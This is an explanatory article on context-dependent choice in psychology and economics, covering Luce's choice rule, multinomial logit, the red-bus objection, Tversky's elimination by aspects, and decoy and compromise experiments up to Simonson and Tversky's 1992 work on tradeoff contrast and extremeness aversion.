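# Context-dependent choice: how the options on offer change the weight of attributes

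## The constant-weights model, Luce's rule and multinomial logit, 1959 to 1974

In context-dependent choice, a person's preference between two options changes with the other options on offer. Psychologists, economists and marketing researchers study it because the models they use most often don't allow for it. In those models, the value of a laptop or a bus ride depends only on its own attributes, such as price or speed, so adding a third option doesn't change the values of the first two. Since the early 1980s, experimenters have reported cases in which adding a third option, sometimes one that hardly anyone picks, moves people from one of the original two to the other. In 1993 the psychologist Amos Tversky and the marketing scholar Itamar Simonson proposed a model in which an option's value depends partly on the other options on offer and on those the person has seen before.

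A choice set is the group of options offered together in one decision. The other options in the set form the local context, and options seen earlier but no longer offered form the background context. The standard models include neither kind of context. They took shape between 1959, when the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published an axiom about choice probabilities, and 1974, when the economist Daniel McFadden's logit model appeared in print. The best-known objection to them dates from 1960.

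### Options as lists of attributes

Take two laptops. Laptop x has a speed rating of 8 out of 10 and a battery that lasts 8 hours. Laptop y has a speed rating of 5 and a battery that lasts 16 hours. To compare them, a modeler first converts each attribute to a score on which more is better. Speed can stay as it is, and battery life can earn one point for every two hours, so that x has the scores (8, 4) and y has the scores (5, 8). (Price fits the same scheme once its sign is reversed.) Call the list of scores t(x). An attribute weight is the number for how much one attribute counts in the total, and w is the list of weights. The value of an option is then

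u(x) = w·t(x) = w₁t₁(x) + w₂t₂(x) + …

With a weight of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on battery life, x is worth 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4, and y is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2. With equal weights of 0.5, x is worth 6.0 and y is worth 6.5, so y now ranks above x.

This is the constant-weights model if w stays the same in every choice set. The weights set a rate of exchange between the two attributes. With weights of 0.6 on speed and 0.4 on battery life, one point of speed makes up for 1.5 points of battery life. Weights can differ between buyers, but in this model each buyer's rate stays the same however many laptops the shop carries and whatever those laptops are like.

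Taken literally, the model implies that a buyer with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 always chooses x. Real people are less consistent, so theorists work with the probability of each choice. This probability can describe one person whose choice varies when the same options come up again, or a random draw from a population whose members each have fixed tastes. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, showed that the two readings are formally equivalent. Economists like the population reading because it fits the classical view of a rational consumer. But the equivalence has a limit, because Davis-Stober, Marley and colleagues, in *An Illustrated Guide to Context Effects*, showed that a context effect can hold for every individual in a population and still be missing from the population's totals, and vice versa.

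### Luce's axiom and the ratio rule

Write P_S(x) for the probability of choosing x from the set S. Luce's axiom concerns a set S that is part of a larger set T. For any x in S,

P_T(x) = P_T(S) × P_S(x)

where P_T(S) is the probability that a choice from T lands somewhere in S. Suppose that customers choose x, y and z with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The choice lands in {x, y} with probability 0.8. If z sells out, the axiom gives x a probability of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and y a probability of 0.375. The people who would have bought z divide between x and y in the proportion of 5 to 3 that held before.

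The ratio rule follows in two lines. Divide both sides of the axiom by P_T(S), which is just the sum of the probabilities P_T(y) over the options y in S. Then let T be the whole collection of options under study and give each option a strength v(x) = P_T(x). The result is Luce's choice rule:

P_S(x) = v(x) / (sum of v(y) over all y in S)

Under Luce's rule, the probability of choosing an option is its strength divided by the sum of the strengths of all options in the set. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, treats the axiom and the rule as interchangeable, assuming that no probability is zero or one. The strengths are unique except for a common multiplier, so doubling all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged.

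Now divide the formula for x by the formula for y. Both have the same denominator, which cancels:

P_S(x) / P_S(y) = v(x) / v(y)

No third option's strength appears on the right-hand side, so no third option can change the ratio. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), or the constant ratio rule. Kenneth Arrow's condition, also called IIA, is different because it restricts how a voting rule may combine many people's rankings into one and doesn't involve probabilities.

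IIA lets an analyst infer a lot from little data. If people choose x over y at odds of 3 to 2 and y over z at odds of 2 to 1, then they must choose x over z at odds of 3 to 1, even if nobody has yet offered them that pair. Offered all three, they must choose in the proportions 3 : 2 : 1, or one half, one third and one sixth. Such exact predictions make the rule easy to refute, and Luce seems to have intended this. According to an appreciation in Decision Science News, he proposed the axiom as a deliberately simple theory with testable consequences, and left out similarity and context on purpose. Where people's choices departed from the axiom, they would show what the theory was missing.

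### From random utility to logit

Luce's axiom constrains probabilities without any account of how a person arrives at a choice. An older line of work begins with the person. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone supposed that each option has a momentary value, made up of a fixed part and a random part, and that people pick whichever option has the highest value at that moment:

U(x) = u(x) + ε(x)

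Thurstone assumed that the random parts follow the normal distribution. For choices between pairs, this gives almost the same numbers as Luce's rule, as a table in Luce's 1959 monograph showed. Adams and Messick had shown in 1957 that a model with random parts matches Luce's rule exactly on pairs only if the difference between two random parts follows the logistic distribution. Their result left open which distribution the random parts themselves should follow, and whether the agreement could extend to larger sets. Yellott credits Holman and Marley with the answer, a distribution in which the probability that ε is at most e equals exp(−exp(−e)). Yellott calls it the double exponential, McFadden the Weibull, and most present-day texts the Gumbel or extreme value distribution.

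The proof is short and worth following. If ε(x) has this distribution, then Y(x) = exp(−ε(x)) behaves like the waiting time for a random event that is equally likely to occur at any moment. Set v(x) = exp(u(x)). Option x has the highest value of u(x) + ε(x) exactly when Y(x)/v(x) is the smallest such number in the set. And Y(x)/v(x) is again a waiting time, for an event that occurs at the rate v(x). The choice has become a race between alarm clocks, one for each option, in which stronger options tend to ring sooner. To find the chance that clock x rings first, take the chance that it rings at time s while all the others are still quiet, and add up over all s:

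∫ v(x)·exp(−v(x)s) · ∏ exp(−v(y)s) ds = v(x) / (sum of all strengths)

where the product runs over the rivals of x and the integral from zero to infinity. This is Luce's rule, with strength equal to the exponential of value. In that form it is the multinomial logit model.

H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak had brought Luce's and Thurstone's ideas into economics in 1960. McFadden, who later recalled in Access Magazine having drawn on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce to find a practical way of putting such ideas into empirical models, circulated *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972) as a working paper two years before its publication. When the value of an option is the constant-weights value, the logit model takes an especially convenient form. Take the logarithm of the ratio of two choice probabilities:

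ln[P(x)/P(y)] = u(x) − u(y) = w·(t(x) − t(y))

The log-odds between two options are the weighted sum of the differences between their attributes. For the two laptops, the differences are +3 in speed and −4 in battery life, so the log-odds are 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2. The odds of choosing x over y are exp(0.2), about 1.22, so people choose x 55% of the time. Adding a third laptop with scores (6, 6) and a value of 6.0 changes the shares to about 40% for x, 33% for y and 27% for the new laptop. The odds between x and y are still 1.22, because both lose the same fraction of their buyers to the third laptop.

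Weights in a logit model express both how a person trades one attribute for another and how consistently the person does it, which causes confusion later on. Multiplying the weights on speed and battery life by five does not change the rate of exchange between them, but it raises the log-odds to 1.0, so people choose x 73% of the time.

Rodríguez's lecture notes present both derivations of the same equation, one from independent extreme value errors and the other from Luce's requirement on odds. Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule for an Arbitrary Collection*, point out that every logistic regression on choice data assumes this equation, that game theorists base a standard model of imperfect play on it, and that neuroscientists and cognitive psychologists use it under the name "softmax".

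Other distributions can match Luce's rule on pairs. Yellott proved that only the Gumbel matches it on sets of three as well, as long as the random parts are independent and share one distribution. Yellott also gave an intuitive reason, using a choice of drinks. A person is offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea or a glass of milk, and takes one. If each drink is replaced with k identical copies and the person still takes only one drink, the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. Among Thurstone's models with independent random parts, only the Gumbel version meets this condition for every k.

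The condition is much harder to accept when someone copies only the coffee. If the three drinks are equally attractive, Luce's rule gives coffee a total probability of k/(k + 2) when there are k cups of coffee, one of tea and one of milk. This probability is one third with one cup of coffee, one half with two and five sixths with ten.

### Random utility, regularity and simple scalability

Conditions weaker than Luce's rule help show exactly what goes wrong in the coffee case. In a random utility model, the chooser picks the option with the highest utility, and utilities vary randomly but do not depend on the choice set. The random parts may have any distribution and may be correlated, as long as ties have zero probability. For a finite number of options, this is equivalent to drawing a complete ranking at random and choosing the highest-ranked option on offer. With three options there are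 six possible rankings, so the model consists of six probabilities, one for each ranking.

Regularity is the condition that adding an option to a set never raises the choice probability of an option already in it. Every random utility model satisfies it. If x has the highest utility among five options at some moment, it also has the highest utility among any three of them that include x. Removing other options therefore never lowers the probability that x is chosen.

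With four or more options, choices can satisfy regularity without fitting any random utility model. Suppose that x gets half the choices against y alone, and still gets half when either z or w is added. Regularity allows the share of x to fall to a quarter when y, z and w are all present, but under a random utility model it must stay at half. Whenever x beats y, it must also beat z, or else adding z would have reduced the share of x. The same argument applies to w. So x beats all three rivals whenever it beats y, which is half the time.

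Simple scalability loosens Luce's rule in another way. Each option still has a single strength, and its choice probability still rises with its own strength and falls with the strengths of its rivals, but any formula with these properties is allowed. Tversky proved that simple scalability is equivalent to a condition on the probabilities alone, called order independence: if people choose x more often than y when both are on offer, then x also draws more choices away from any third option than y does when only one of them is offered alongside it.

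A numerical example from Davis-Stober and colleagues illustrates the differences. Suppose that x gets 45% of choices against z, and y gets 35% against z. The table gives the shares that each condition permits when x, y and z are all on offer.

| Condition | Permitted shares in {x, y, z} |
|---|---|
| Luce's rule | x 35%, y 23%, z 42%, and no others |
| Regularity | x at most 45%, y at most 35%, z at most 55% |
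| Simple scalability | any shares in which z leads x and x leads y |

Luce's rule implies simple scalability and, by way of the Gumbel distribution, random utility. Random utility in turn implies regularity, and with only three options the two permit the same shares. Neither random utility nor simple scalability implies the other. A share of 90% for z is compatible with simple scalability but breaks regularity, and therefore random utility. An example of a random utility model that is not simply scalable requires options that resemble each other.

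### Debreu's objection and the red bus

The economist Gérard Debreu supplied such options in a 1960 review of Luce's book. Later writers present his argument as a choice among music recordings. A listener picks a Debussy recording over a recording of a Beethoven symphony three times in five. A second recording of the same symphony then goes on sale, and the listener has no preference between the two Beethovens. Under Luce's rule the strengths are 3, 2 and 2, so the chance of choosing Debussy drops from 3/5 to 3/7. The rule therefore predicts that the listener will now choose Beethoven more often than Debussy, only because there are two recordings of the symphony. McFadden sums up the objection by saying that the rule gives too high a joint probability to two options that the chooser sees as similar.

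The best-known version comes from the 1974 publication of McFadden's logit paper. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company adds a blue bus, identical except for the paint. Since the commuter does not care about color, the two buses have equal strength, and both equal the car's. The comparison is then:

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1/2 | 1/2 | – |
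| After, under Luce's rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| After, by common sense | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Intuitively, the odds of choosing the car over the red bus should rise from 1 : 1 to 2 : 1 when some buses are repainted, but IIA requires them to stay the same. The error grows as more colors are added. With ten colors, Luce's rule predicts that the commuter will take the car one day in eleven.

No choice of attribute weights fixes this. The two buses have the same scores on everything that matters to the commuter, so they have the same value under any w. The problem comes from assuming that the random parts are independent. Whatever makes the red bus attractive on a given morning, such as rain or a lack of parking, also makes the blue bus attractive.

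In 1965, Luce and Patrick Suppes attributed to the statistician L. J. Savage an example that violates simple scalability as well as Luce's rule. The options are a pony and two bicycles. In McFadden's numerical version, each option in any pair is chosen with probability 1/2, but when all three are offered, the pony is chosen with probability 1/2 and each bicycle with probability 1/4. Since the pony is chosen more often than the first bicycle from the full set, order independence requires that it also be chosen more often when each is paired with the second bicycle, but in those pairs both are chosen with probability 1/2.

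In Savage's own version, the second bicycle has a small extra, such as a speedometer. A child who is equally likely to choose the pony or the plain bicycle would still choose the better bicycle over the plain one nearly always, say 99 times in 100. Because of the even odds, any simply scalable model gives the pony and the plain bicycle the same strength. It therefore predicts that the child would also choose the better bicycle over the pony 99 times in 100, even though a speedometer should have little effect on that choice.

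All of these are thought experiments, and how convincing they are depends on whether the reader finds the probabilities plausible. Tversky also cited empirical evidence against simple scalability, for which Davis-Stober and colleagues list five papers published between 1958 and 1969.

Economists responded by dropping independence. In a model that McFadden describes, each person's attribute weights are drawn from a distribution over the population. Suppose half of a town's commuters value the car 4 units above a bus, the other half value a bus 4 units above the car, and each commuter follows the logit formula exactly. With one bus, the town splits evenly. After the blue bus arrives, the car keeps 49% and the buses get about 26% each, because most people who wanted the car wanted it by a wide margin. IIA therefore fails for the town even though it holds for every commuter. The weights differ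 from one person to the next, but each person's weights stay the same whatever the choice set, so this is still a constant-weights model.

McFadden judged the probabilities too laborious to compute for routine estimation when errors were normal and there were more than four options. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called IIA "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and offered a feasible method for models with correlated errors.

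### Tversky's elimination by aspects

Tversky's answer, published in 1972, was psychological. It began from a prediction about similar options. Let x and y resemble each other, and let z be unlike both. An option's relative share is its share counted only among choices of that option or one named rival. Adding y to the set {x, z} should then reduce the relative share of x against z:

P(x from {x, z}) > P(x from {x, y, z}) / [P(x from {x, y, z}) + P(z from {x, y, z})]

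This is the similarity effect, in which an added option takes more share from the option it resembles than from the others. In the common-sense version of the bus story, the red bus's share of the choices that go to either it or the car falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Tversky expected the effect to run both ways, with y reducing x's relative share and x reducing y's, and tested this on individuals' repeated choices. Davis-Stober and colleagues interpret much of the 1972 evidence as supporting an effect in one direction more strongly than an effect in both.

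To explain the effect, Tversky gave up scores and described each option as a set of aspects, features that it either has or lacks. Frank Restle had proposed a version for pairs ten years earlier. As the lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* present it, the chooser picks an aspect at random, takes the option that has it if the other lacks it, and otherwise tries another aspect. Tversky's elimination by aspects covers choice sets of any size:

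1. Ignore every aspect that all the remaining options have, since it cannot separate them.
2. Pick one of the other aspects at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. Eliminate every option that lacks this aspect.
4. Repeat with the survivors until one option is left.

The website entry *Elimination by aspects* illustrates the idea with a traveler who rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the rest by walking distance from the beach, then by guest reviews. The traveler applies these criteria in a fixed order of importance. In Tversky's model the order is random, though aspects with more weight tend to come earlier, and this randomness is why the model yields probabilities.

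Here is the bus problem again. Let the car have one aspect, privacy, with weight 1. Let both buses have the aspect "no need to park", with weight 0.98, and let each bus also have its color, with weight 0.02. Between the car and the red bus, the weights are 1 against 0.98 + 0.02, so the odds are even. Between the two buses, only the colors differ, and the odds are even again. With all three on offer, the weights add up to 2.02:

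- Privacy comes up first with probability 1/2.02, and the commuter takes the car.
- "No need to park" comes up first with probability 0.98/2.02. The car is out, and the buses divide this equally.
- Each color comes up first with probability 0.02/2.02 and decides the choice at once.

The car therefore gets 49.5% and each bus 25.25%, very close to what common sense suggests. The procedure also handles the speedometer example. Both bicycles share an aspect of weight 1, the better one also has a speedometer of weight 0.02, and the pony has its own aspect of weight 1. The better bicycle always beats the plain one, since they differ only in the speedometer, but it beats the pony with probability 1.02/2.02, or about 50.5%. When no two options share an aspect, the first aspect selected eliminates all but one option, and the procedure reduces to Luce's rule.

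Tversky proved in *Choice by elimination* (1972) that the procedure is a random utility model, even though an aspect that separates the options in one choice set may be useless in another. One way to see this is to imagine that the chooser draws the entire order of aspects before seeing any options, with heavier aspects again more likely to come early. The chooser then goes down the list, skipping any aspect that does not separate the remaining options. Skipping does not change the relative chances of the other aspects, so the choice probabilities are the same as in the original procedure for every choice set. Each complete order of aspects also ranks all the options, with x above y if the first aspect on which they differ is one that x has. Drawing a random order of aspects therefore produces a random ranking of the options that does not depend on which of them are offered, as a random utility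 model requires.

Elimination by aspects therefore obeys regularity. A new option can take a large share of choices from the option it resembles, and in the example the blue bus cuts the red bus's share from 50% to about 25%. But no set of aspects and weights would let the blue bus raise the red bus's share above 50%. Experimenters began to report such increases in 1982, using decoys.

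## Framing, decoys and compromise in experiments, 1981 to 1989

The best-known objections to Luce's rule were thought experiments. In the 1980s researchers put small choice problems to groups of people, mostly students, and counted the answers. Some experiments added a third option, while others kept the options the same and changed the wording of the problem or the kind of answer they asked for.

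### A $5 saving on a calculator

In 1981 Tversky and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine buying a jacket for $125 and a calculator for $15. The salesman mentions that another branch of the store, 20 minutes' drive away, has the calculator on sale for $10. Would they make the trip? A second group read the same story with the prices swapped, so that the jacket cost $15 and the calculator cost $125, or $120 at the other branch. In the first group, of 93 people, 68% would make the trip. In the second, of 88 people, only 29% would. (Later retellings often change the prices.)

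Both groups faced the same trade, 20 minutes for $5. Put a weight of m on each dollar and a weight of t on each minute. A person with constant weights drives if 5m is greater than 20t, which means that the person values an hour at less than $15. This condition doesn't depend on the price of the calculator. People value their time differently, but two groups drawn from the same population should contain about the same proportion of people who value an hour at less than $15. The gap of 39 points is more than five times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. People may care less about a dollar when the bill is large, but that wouldn't explain the gap either, because the total bill in both versions is $140 without the trip and $135 with it.

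Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge the saving against the price of the calculator and ignore the jacket. They added that a given difference in price matters less when the prices are high. Suppose, for illustration, that the felt cost of an item is the square root of its price. A cut from $15 to $10 then reduces the felt cost by 0.71, and a cut from $125 to $120 reduces it by 0.23. The same $5 counts about three times as much when the calculator costs $15, as if the weight on money had tripled while the weight on time stayed the same.

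The trip was imaginary, but Tversky and Kahneman pointed to actual shop prices that fit the pattern. John Pratt, David Wise and Richard Zeckhauser found that when one product's average price is twice another's, its price varies 1.86 times as much from store to store. If shoppers worked equally hard to save a dollar on everything, the spread should be about the same for cheap and expensive products. This evidence is indirect, since sellers' costs may also vary more for expensive goods.

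### Decoys and the target's share

In the calculator problem people always have the same two options, to drive or to stay, whereas the decoy experiments changed the choice set. Huber, Payne and Puto (1982), in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives*, had 153 business students choose among cars, restaurants, beers, lotteries, photographic films and television sets. Each option had two attributes, and in each basic pair each option was better than the other on one of them.

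One pair of beers consisted of a six-pack at $1.80 with a quality rating of 50 out of 100 and a six-pack at $2.60 with a rating of 70. If a third beer is added at $1.80 with a rating of 40, there is no reason to buy it, because it costs the same as the first and has a lower rating. It is still cheaper than the second, however. The third beer is the decoy, the first is the target, and the second is the competitor. An attraction effect occurs if the decoy raises the target's share. When the target is at least as good as the decoy on every attribute, as it is here, researchers also use the term asymmetric dominance.

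Huber and colleagues placed the decoy in four positions, each for a different reason. The table shows the beer version of each position and the target's average gain across all six products.

| Position of the decoy | Decoy beer | Average gain for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Range: extends the scale on which the target is weak | $1.80, quality 40 | 13 points |
| Extreme range: extends that scale further | $1.80, quality 30 | 13 points |
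| Frequency: adds a level on the scale on which the target is strong | $2.20, quality 50 | 4 points |
| Range and frequency together | $2.20, quality 40 | 8 points |

Either option in a pair could be the target, depending on the decoy's position, so a general liking for cheap beer or comfortable cars could not explain the result. One car's share rose from 44% to 66% after a range decoy was added. Across all products and decoy positions, the target's share rose by an average of 9.2 percentage points, with increases in 18 of 24 cases. The average gain ranged from 2 points for lotteries to 16 for television sets. Students chose the decoy only 2% of the time.

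Those figures compare different groups of students. Huber and colleagues also had 93 of the students choose again two weeks later, without the decoys. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it, a much weaker effect. They suspected that many students had repeated their earlier answers. In 63% of the 109 cases where a student switched between target and competitor, the student had chosen the target when the decoy was present.

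The car result breaks IIA, since the odds between the two cars moved from about 4 : 5 to about 2 : 1. Adding the blue bus also breaks IIA, but it only takes passengers away from the red bus and the car. The decoy raised the first car's share above the 44% it had in the pair. Under regularity, adding a third car cannot raise that share.

Every random utility model satisfies regularity, so none can reproduce this result, even with correlated errors or attribute weights that vary from person to person. Elimination by aspects cannot reproduce it either, for the same reason.

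Before 1982 regularity seemed to hold. Luce wrote in 1977 that it was the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. Ruth Corbin and A. A. J. Marley had described possible exceptions in 1974, but these relied on special rules. In one, a woman in a small town does not want a hat that someone else could also buy, so adding a second copy of one hat makes her more likely to choose a different one. Huber and colleagues found violations in ordinary product choices without any such rule. They explained the earlier results by arguing that the new option in most tests took many choices from the others, which could hide any help it gave to one of them, whereas a decoy that almost nobody picks takes very few.

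If nobody picks the decoy, any shift between the other two options violates regularity, since the share of one of them must rise. Huber and colleagues made this point themselves. The direction of the shift is therefore the more important result. They had predicted it, and it ran against the similarity effect. Decoys usually lie closer to the target than to the competitor, so under the similarity effect the target should have lost the most share.

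### What the decoy might be doing to the weights

The four positions also tested explanations of the effect. According to the range idea, a gap seems smaller when the options cover a wider scale. The two original beers differ by 20 points of quality, which is the whole range on offer. A decoy at quality 40 widens the range to 30 points, so the competitor's advantage covers only two thirds of it. People may then give each point of quality less weight, which helps the cheaper target. A decoy at quality 30 would shrink the advantage to half the range, so it should help the target more. Huber and colleagues found that it didn't, and concluded that widening the range could not be the whole explanation.

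Under the frequency idea, a decoy adds a value on the attribute where the target is strong. For example, a decoy at $2.20 adds a price between $1.80 and $2.60, which may draw attention to cost or make the 80-cent difference feel larger. The 4-point gain with a decoy in this position was not statistically significant.

Other explanations don't involve weights. A student might compare the options in pairs and choose the one with the most wins, which favors the target because it beats the decoy. Comparing the target with the decoy is also much easier than comparing either with the competitor, so a student who wants to save effort may make only that comparison. Or a student who hasn't yet noticed that the decoy is inferior may assume that every brand on the list is popular, and infer from the two similar brands that others like that type. The choice percentages alone could not distinguish these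 explanations, so Huber and colleagues called for experiments that measured weights directly or traced the steps of the decision.

### Choosing and matching

Other experiments kept the options the same and varied the task, and these led to a formal statement that weights change. In *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (2012) compared two ways of finding out what people prefer. In choice, a person picks one of the options. In matching, the person fills in a missing number to make two options equally attractive, for example the chance of winning $750 that would be as good as a 1 in 10 chance of winning $2,500. Standard theory assumes procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent methods must reveal the same order of preference, just as a pan balance and a spring scale should show the same stone to be heavier.

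One of their problems concerned road safety in Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents. Program X would cost $55 million a year and reduce annual deaths to 500. Program Y would cost $12 million and reduce them to 570. When people had to choose, 67% took X, the program that saves more lives. In the matching version, people saw the programs with one number missing, such as the cost of X, and supplied a number that made the two equally good. Someone who thought X would be as good as Y if X cost $40 million must prefer Y when X costs $55 million. By this test, only 4% preferred X.

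Compared with Y, X saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. In the constant-weights model, a person who values a life at more than that chooses X and also fills in a cost above $55 million. The percentage of people who choose X should therefore be about equal to the percentage who fill in a cost above $55 million.

Contingent weighting keeps the weighted sum but lets the weights depend on the task. In a simple form, the value of an option x is

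u(x) = a·f(x₁) + b·g(x₂)

where f and g turn the two attributes into scores and do not change, while a and b take one pair of values in choice and another in matching. Let x₁ be the more prominent attribute, the one that most people consider more important. Tversky and colleagues proposed that the ratio a/b is higher in choice than in matching. This is the prominence effect. For example, a person might trade at $1 million per life in choice and at $300,000 per life in matching. When choosing, the person values the 70 lives at $70 million, more than the extra $43 million, and picks X. When matching, the same person sets the cost of X at 12 + 70 × 0.3 = $33 million, which implies a preference for Y at the actual prices.

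The proposed reason is that people think differently when choosing than when matching. They can choose by deciding that lives matter more than money and taking the program that saves more lives. To match, they have to work out how much of one attribute makes up for how much of the other. Slovic had already reported in 1975 that people choosing between two options they value equally tend to take the one that is better on the more important attribute.

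This was the first formal model in this line of work in which attribute weights depend on the task. It did not cover decoys, because the weights a and b depend on the kind of answer people give, not on the other options in the set.

### Compromise options

Slovic thought that people break ties by the more important attribute because such a choice is easy to justify. Simonson (1989) built on this idea in *Choice Based on Reasons*, proposing that people who are unsure of their preferences choose the option supported by the best reasons, and that the other options on offer can supply reasons. A decoy gives people a reason to choose the target, namely that the target is plainly better than the decoy. The decoy effect was already known, so Simonson also used the idea to predict something new. If people can't decide which of two attributes matters more, an option in the middle should appeal to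 them because it gives up neither. Simonson called this the compromise effect.

The main experiment involved 372 students at three American universities. One problem used a series of five pocket calculators with the same price. The simplest had 8 functions and a 1% chance of needing repair within two years, and the most elaborate had 40 functions and a 9% chance. Each student chose among three neighboring models. The calculator with 16 functions got 48% of choices when it was in the middle and 26% when it was the simplest of the three.

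Losing the middle position may not explain all of the 16-function calculator's drop, because the 32-function model may also have been a stronger rival than the 8-function model it replaced. Comparing the 16-function calculator with the 24-function one avoids this problem, since both were available both times. The 24-function model got at most 47% when the 16-function model was in the middle, slightly less than the 16-function model itself. It led by 45% to 26% when it held the middle position. Under IIA, the ratio between their shares should have stayed the same.

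Simonson's battery problem is an even cleaner test because the third option was out of stock, so it could not take customers from the other two. Students chose between a battery that lasts 12 hours with a 2% risk of corrosion and one that lasts 14 hours with a 4% risk. When they also read about an out-of-stock battery that lasted 10 hours with no risk of corrosion, the 12-hour battery was the middle option and 66% chose it. When the out-of-stock battery lasted 16 hours with a 6% risk, the 12-hour battery was at one end of the range and 40% chose it.

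In a similar problem about apartments, the students divided evenly between one 11 miles away in very good condition and one 6 miles away in fair condition. When the list also included a shabbier apartment 1 mile away that was no longer available, 66% chose the one at 6 miles. Across five product categories, an option's share rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points when it was in the middle, and the increase was statistically significant in nine of eleven comparisons.

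Whether a compromise effect violates regularity depends on how one defines the effect. Davis-Stober and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which adding an option raises the middle option's total share, from a weak form, in which it raises only the middle option's share relative to the option at the other end. The strong form violates regularity, while the weak form violates IIA but is compatible with some random utility models. They attribute the strong form to Simonson, but his stated hypothesis was only that an existing option gains share relative to the other existing option when a new option is added next to it. The calculator figures compare two sets of three options, so they can be used to test IIA but not regularity. The battery results pose a different problem for random utility models, because the two batteries on sale were the same in both versions and should have had the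 same shares if utilities do not depend on context.

### Having to justify a choice

If people base their choices on reasons, an audience should strengthen the effects. Simonson promised half of the students that their answers would stay confidential. The others put their names on the questionnaire and learned that the class would evaluate their choices and might ask them to explain.

The prediction held for decoys. One problem offered a beer at $2.80 with a quality rating of 75 and a beer at $1.90 with a rating of 65. Among students whose answers were confidential, 67% chose the expensive beer when the decoy favored it and 57% when the decoy favored the cheap one. Among those who expected an audience, the figures were 87% and 53%. Across the two beers and two cars in this part of the study, the decoy's effect was on average 17 points larger with an audience.

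Simonson summarized the results with a multinomial logit model that had an extra term for context. Each option first received a constant-weights value, based on how important the student had said each attribute was. Being the decoy's target added 1.17 to an option's value, which multiplies its odds by about 3.2. With an audience, it added 1.61, which multiplies the odds by 5. In the compromise problems, being the middle option added 0.63, for a factor of 1.9. The extra terms measure what the students' stated weights leave unexplained. As Simonson noted, they also mean that the model is no longer a random utility model, because an option's value depends on the set it is in.

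An audience made much less difference to the compromise effect. In a pilot study with 147 students, an audience strengthened the effect significantly, but in the main experiment the difference was close to zero. Simonson attributed this to a weak manipulation at two of the three universities, where fewer students seem to have believed that anyone would question them. The difference was significant at the third university, but this is not strong evidence because the subgroup was picked out afterwards.

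A follow-up with 100 other students suggests another reason. The students judged that choosing the target of a decoy would be easy to justify and unlikely to attract criticism. A middle option also seemed unlikely to attract criticism, but no easier to justify, because it is not the best on any attribute. Some described people who prefer middle options as "wishy washy".

### Reasons or weights

To study their reasoning, Simonson had graduate students think aloud while choosing. One student had rated the importance of distance in choosing a supermarket as 10 out of 10 and variety as 4. The student first leaned toward the nearest store, but switched to the one with the most variety after noticing that it was both closer and better stocked than a third store. That comparison seems to have changed the student's choice, even though the student's ratings favored the nearest store.

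People who chose a middle option usually gave its position as their reason. They also took longer to decide. Of their spoken accounts, 71% were longer than the median, compared with 32% for people who chose an option at either end. This counts against the view that both effects are mental shortcuts. The effect of an audience on decoys also counts against it, because people who expect to explain themselves generally think harder. Simonson concluded that when weighing the attributes does not settle the choice, people use dominance or the middle position to break the tie.

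On this account, a decoy can work without changing how much anyone cares about price or quality. It has the most effect on people who don't know how much they care about each, and it gives them an argument that holds whatever the weights are. The weakness of the theory is that almost anything can serve as a reason, and Simonson admitted that it is hard to list the relevant reasons beforehand. For example, even when the decoy favored the cheap beer, an audience hardly raised that beer's share, which was 42% without an audience and 44% with one. Simonson guessed that students expected their classmates to think better of someone who bought the good beer.

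Simonson also mentioned an explanation of compromise based more closely on attribute values. Kahneman and Tversky had argued in 1979 that losses count for more than gains of the same size. If people take the middle option as their starting point, moving to either end means a loss on one attribute and a gain on the other, and the loss counts for more. Simonson and Tversky developed this idea in 1992 and called it extremeness aversion.

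## Simonson and Tversky's 1992 experiments on tradeoffs and extremes

Simonson's theory was hard to test because he could not list beforehand which reasons would sway people. In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) proposed two hypotheses whose predictions depend only on where the options lie relative to one another, so an experimenter can work them out before anyone chooses.

The first hypothesis, tradeoff contrast, is that a rate of exchange between attributes may look better or worse depending on the other rates a person has seen, just as a circle looks larger among small circles than among large ones. For example, if a computer with 640K of memory costs $1,000 and one with 960K costs $1,200, the extra memory costs about 63 cents per K. A buyer who has also looked at computers on which extra memory costs more per K should be more willing to pay the $200.

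The second hypothesis, extremeness aversion, is that people like an option more when it lies between the others than when it lies at one end.

Simonson and Tversky ran 22 experiments, each with 100 to 220 participants. About two thirds were business students and the rest were psychology students, from three universities on the West Coast of the United States. In class, they filled in a "Survey of Consumer Preferences" with 3 to 14 choice problems, and different groups received different versions of each problem. The materials were more realistic than those in earlier studies, which described beers by quality ratings. Students saw color pictures and descriptions from a merchandise catalog, or handled paper towels. In several experiments, students knew that some of them, picked at random, would receive what they had chosen.

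Most of the choices were hypothetical, and many groups were small. If two groups have 50 students each and about half of each group chooses an option, the standard error of the difference is 10 percentage points, so a gap of less than about 20 points could easily be due to chance. Students filling in a form may also be easier to sway than regular customers. Simonson and Tversky expected context to matter little to someone who habitually buys the same brand.

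### Options seen earlier

To study background context, Simonson and Tversky first had students make three choices, each between two personal computers. Extra memory cost $4 per K in every pair for one group and 50 cents per K for the other. Both groups then chose from the same two new pairs, in which extra memory cost $2 per K. One of these pairs was 640K for $1,380 and 840K for $1,780. On average, 52% of the students who had first seen expensive memory chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18% of those who had first seen cheap memory.

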